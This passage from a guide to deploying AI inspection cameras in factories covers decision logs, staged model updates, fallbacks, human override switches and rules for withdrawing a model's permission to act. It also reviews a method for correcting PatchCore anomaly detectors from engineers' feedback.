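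For each decision, the log should record the time, device, model version, threshold, score and action, and who confirmed, cancelled or reversed it. It should also record the item's serial or batch number, so that staff can find cleared items if the model turns out to be faulty. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) describes a system that saves storage by keeping a 2-kilobyte numerical summary of each image, which adds up to about 27 gigabytes a month. An inspector can't recheck a part from such a summary, so the factory should keep the images of flagged items, overrides and a random sample of cleared items.

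### Updating many devices

An update replaces the model that passed the trial, so the new model shouldn't automatically keep the old one's permission to act. PIC/S would have factories assess every change to the model, the system or the process, and justify any decision not to retest. It also rules out using models for critical tasks if they keep learning during use. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) is less strict and proposes monitoring such models and taking them offline if their errors rise too far.

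A faulty update can reach every device before anyone notices. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes this happening at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects internet traffic. One of its machine-learning models estimates whether a website's visitors are people or bots, using a file that the company refreshed every few minutes and sent to its whole network. A database change more than doubled the number of entries in the file, pushing it over a limit in the software. Many websites showed errors for about three hours. An older version of the software showed no errors but gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people.

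Cloudflare now releases most such changes gradually and reverts them automatically if problems appear. For some services, it updates free customers first. A factory with 20 cameras could run a new model in shadow mode on one camera, let it act on one line, and then update the rest. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes a similar sequence and stresses that the versions of the code, data processing and model must match. A camera's threshold should be released together with them.

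Shadow mode is useful for testing updates because some faults appear only under live conditions. In experiments on AI for robots, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that shadow mode revealed an average of 25 faults per run that isolated tests had missed. The isolated tests found every case in which an update had made the robot worse at recovering from errors, so shadow mode doesn't replace them.

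The automatic checks should examine the model's decisions as well as whether the software is running, because a model that passes every part, defective or not, may produce no error messages. Each device should also report its version, and a device that missed an update should only alert staff until someone has checked it.

### When part of the system fails

The controller must never treat a lack of output from the model as "no defect found". It can check for a signal from the model every second, for example, and treat the model as failed if the signal stops. The right response then depends on whether it is worse to hold items back or to let them through.

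| Failure | Camera that stops a jammed conveyor | Camera that clears flagged boards | Missed-scan camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Keeps stopping the line; a lamp beside it replaces messages | Keeps clearing for a set time while it stores its logs locally | Keeps prompting; a light on the till calls staff |
| Camera or lamp | Alerts staff to watch the line; the overload switch still works | Sends every flagged board to a person | Lets sales continue without checks |
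| Model | Loads the last approved version, with staff watching meanwhile | Loads the last approved version, with people examining boards meanwhile | Loads the last approved version, with sales continuing meanwhile |

Cloudflare follows a similar order. If its software can't read a new configuration, it uses the old one. If the old one isn't available, each service either lets traffic through or blocks it, as the company decided in advance. A factory can fall back on people only if enough of them are on duty. Otherwise, the line has to slow down or boards have to wait.

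Anyone working at a line should be able to switch the AI from acting to only alerting staff, without asking a manager. Only a named person who has read the results should be able to restore its permission to act, preferably someone who isn't responsible for production targets. The operator still decides when the machine can restart.

The switch must work even when other systems fail. During the 2025 outage, most of Cloudflare's customers couldn't log in to its control panel, because the login page depended on a service that had failed. The company has since given staff backup access to 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 people. A factory could hold a similar drill by disconnecting the network for ten minutes and asking the night shift to switch the AI to flagging.

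### Results that return a system to flagging only

Factories should write the withdrawal rules at the same time as the pass marks, before anyone has a reason to defend the system. The limits below are examples.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Four false stops in a week, when the limit averages one | The system only flags jams |
| Two slipped defects in 2,000 random checks, or one that could injure someone | People examine every flagged board again |
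| The model clears a stored defect that it used to catch | The same, on every device with that version |
| The share of flagged or cleared items doubles or halves without explanation | People examine every flagged board until staff find the cause |
| A new product, supplier, lamp or inspection limit | Shadow mode for the affected items until the model passes again |
| Missing logs or skipped random checks | The system only flags, because nobody can tell how well it is working |

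Chance alone will sometimes trigger these rules. A system that averages one false stop a week will have four or more in about 2% of weeks, or about once a year. Two or more slipped defects will turn up in 2,000 checks about 4% of the time if a model's slip rate is 1%, and about 80% of the time if it is 10%. A stricter rule would catch more bad models but also suspend more good ones.

Whether staff should withdraw a system's permission to act depends on the kind of error it makes. If the jam detector starts missing jams, staff should leave its automatic stop on, because it still catches some of them, and watch the line themselves. If a model wrongly clears defective items, staff should withdraw its permission to clear items and recheck those it has cleared since its last good test.

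### Correcting a model without retraining

A model that has lost permission to act because of false alarms usually needs retraining, which can take weeks or months in a regulated factory. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) proposes a much faster repair for PatchCore, one of the 19 detectors tested on the Los Alamos parts.

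PatchCore stores small patches from images of good parts. It divides each new image into 784 patches and flags the image if any patch differs too much from the stored ones. When a quality engineer marks a flagged image as normal, the software adds patches from it to the stored set. The change takes effect immediately, and the engineer needs no programming skills.

Abbas and colleagues tested this on the 15 product categories in MVTec AD. Using separate images, they measured the chance that the model ranks a random defective image as more abnormal than a random good one. For toothbrushes, it rose from 0.826 to 0.972 after about 13 reviews, and for metal nuts from 0.900 to 0.998 after about 20. At a minute per image, those reviews would take about 13 to 20 minutes.

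Six other categories stayed level or got worse. A filter that adds only patches unlike those already in memory largely fixed the problem in five of the six, but it reduced the gains on toothbrushes and metal nuts. With the filter, the method also helped models that started with only ten good images, significantly improving 12 of the 15 categories and significantly harming none. It could therefore be especially useful on a new production line.

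These results assume a perfect reviewer, because every answer in the experiment came from the dataset's labels. A real engineer will sometimes mark a defect as normal, and one such mistake can add as many as 784 patches to the memory. They would make up about 6% of a full memory of 12,000 patches, but a model that started with ten images has only 78 patches, and they would outnumber those by ten to one. The filter offers little protection because it lets in unfamiliar patches, and the patches that show a defect are likely to be unfamiliar.

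The mistake would also be hard to notice or undo. The model may stop flagging similar defects, so the engineer never sees another one. Even if someone reports a missed defect, marking it as a defect barely helps. When the simulated reviewer corrected only missed defects in the toothbrush images, the score fell from 0.826 to 0.814. In practice the engineer can make the model more tolerant but not stricter. The engineer also can't judge the model by its record on images already reviewed, because that record improves even when performance on new images gets worse.

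The method is still worth using because a few quick checks remove much of the risk. Engineers should have a "not sure" button that changes nothing, and a second person should confirm each "normal" verdict while the memory is small. After every session, the software can run the 300 stored defects through the corrected model, which takes five minutes at one second per image. If the model misses a defect it caught before, the software should restore the previous memory. Until the corrected model passes the full trial, it can suggest which flags are false, but a person should examine every item it would clear.
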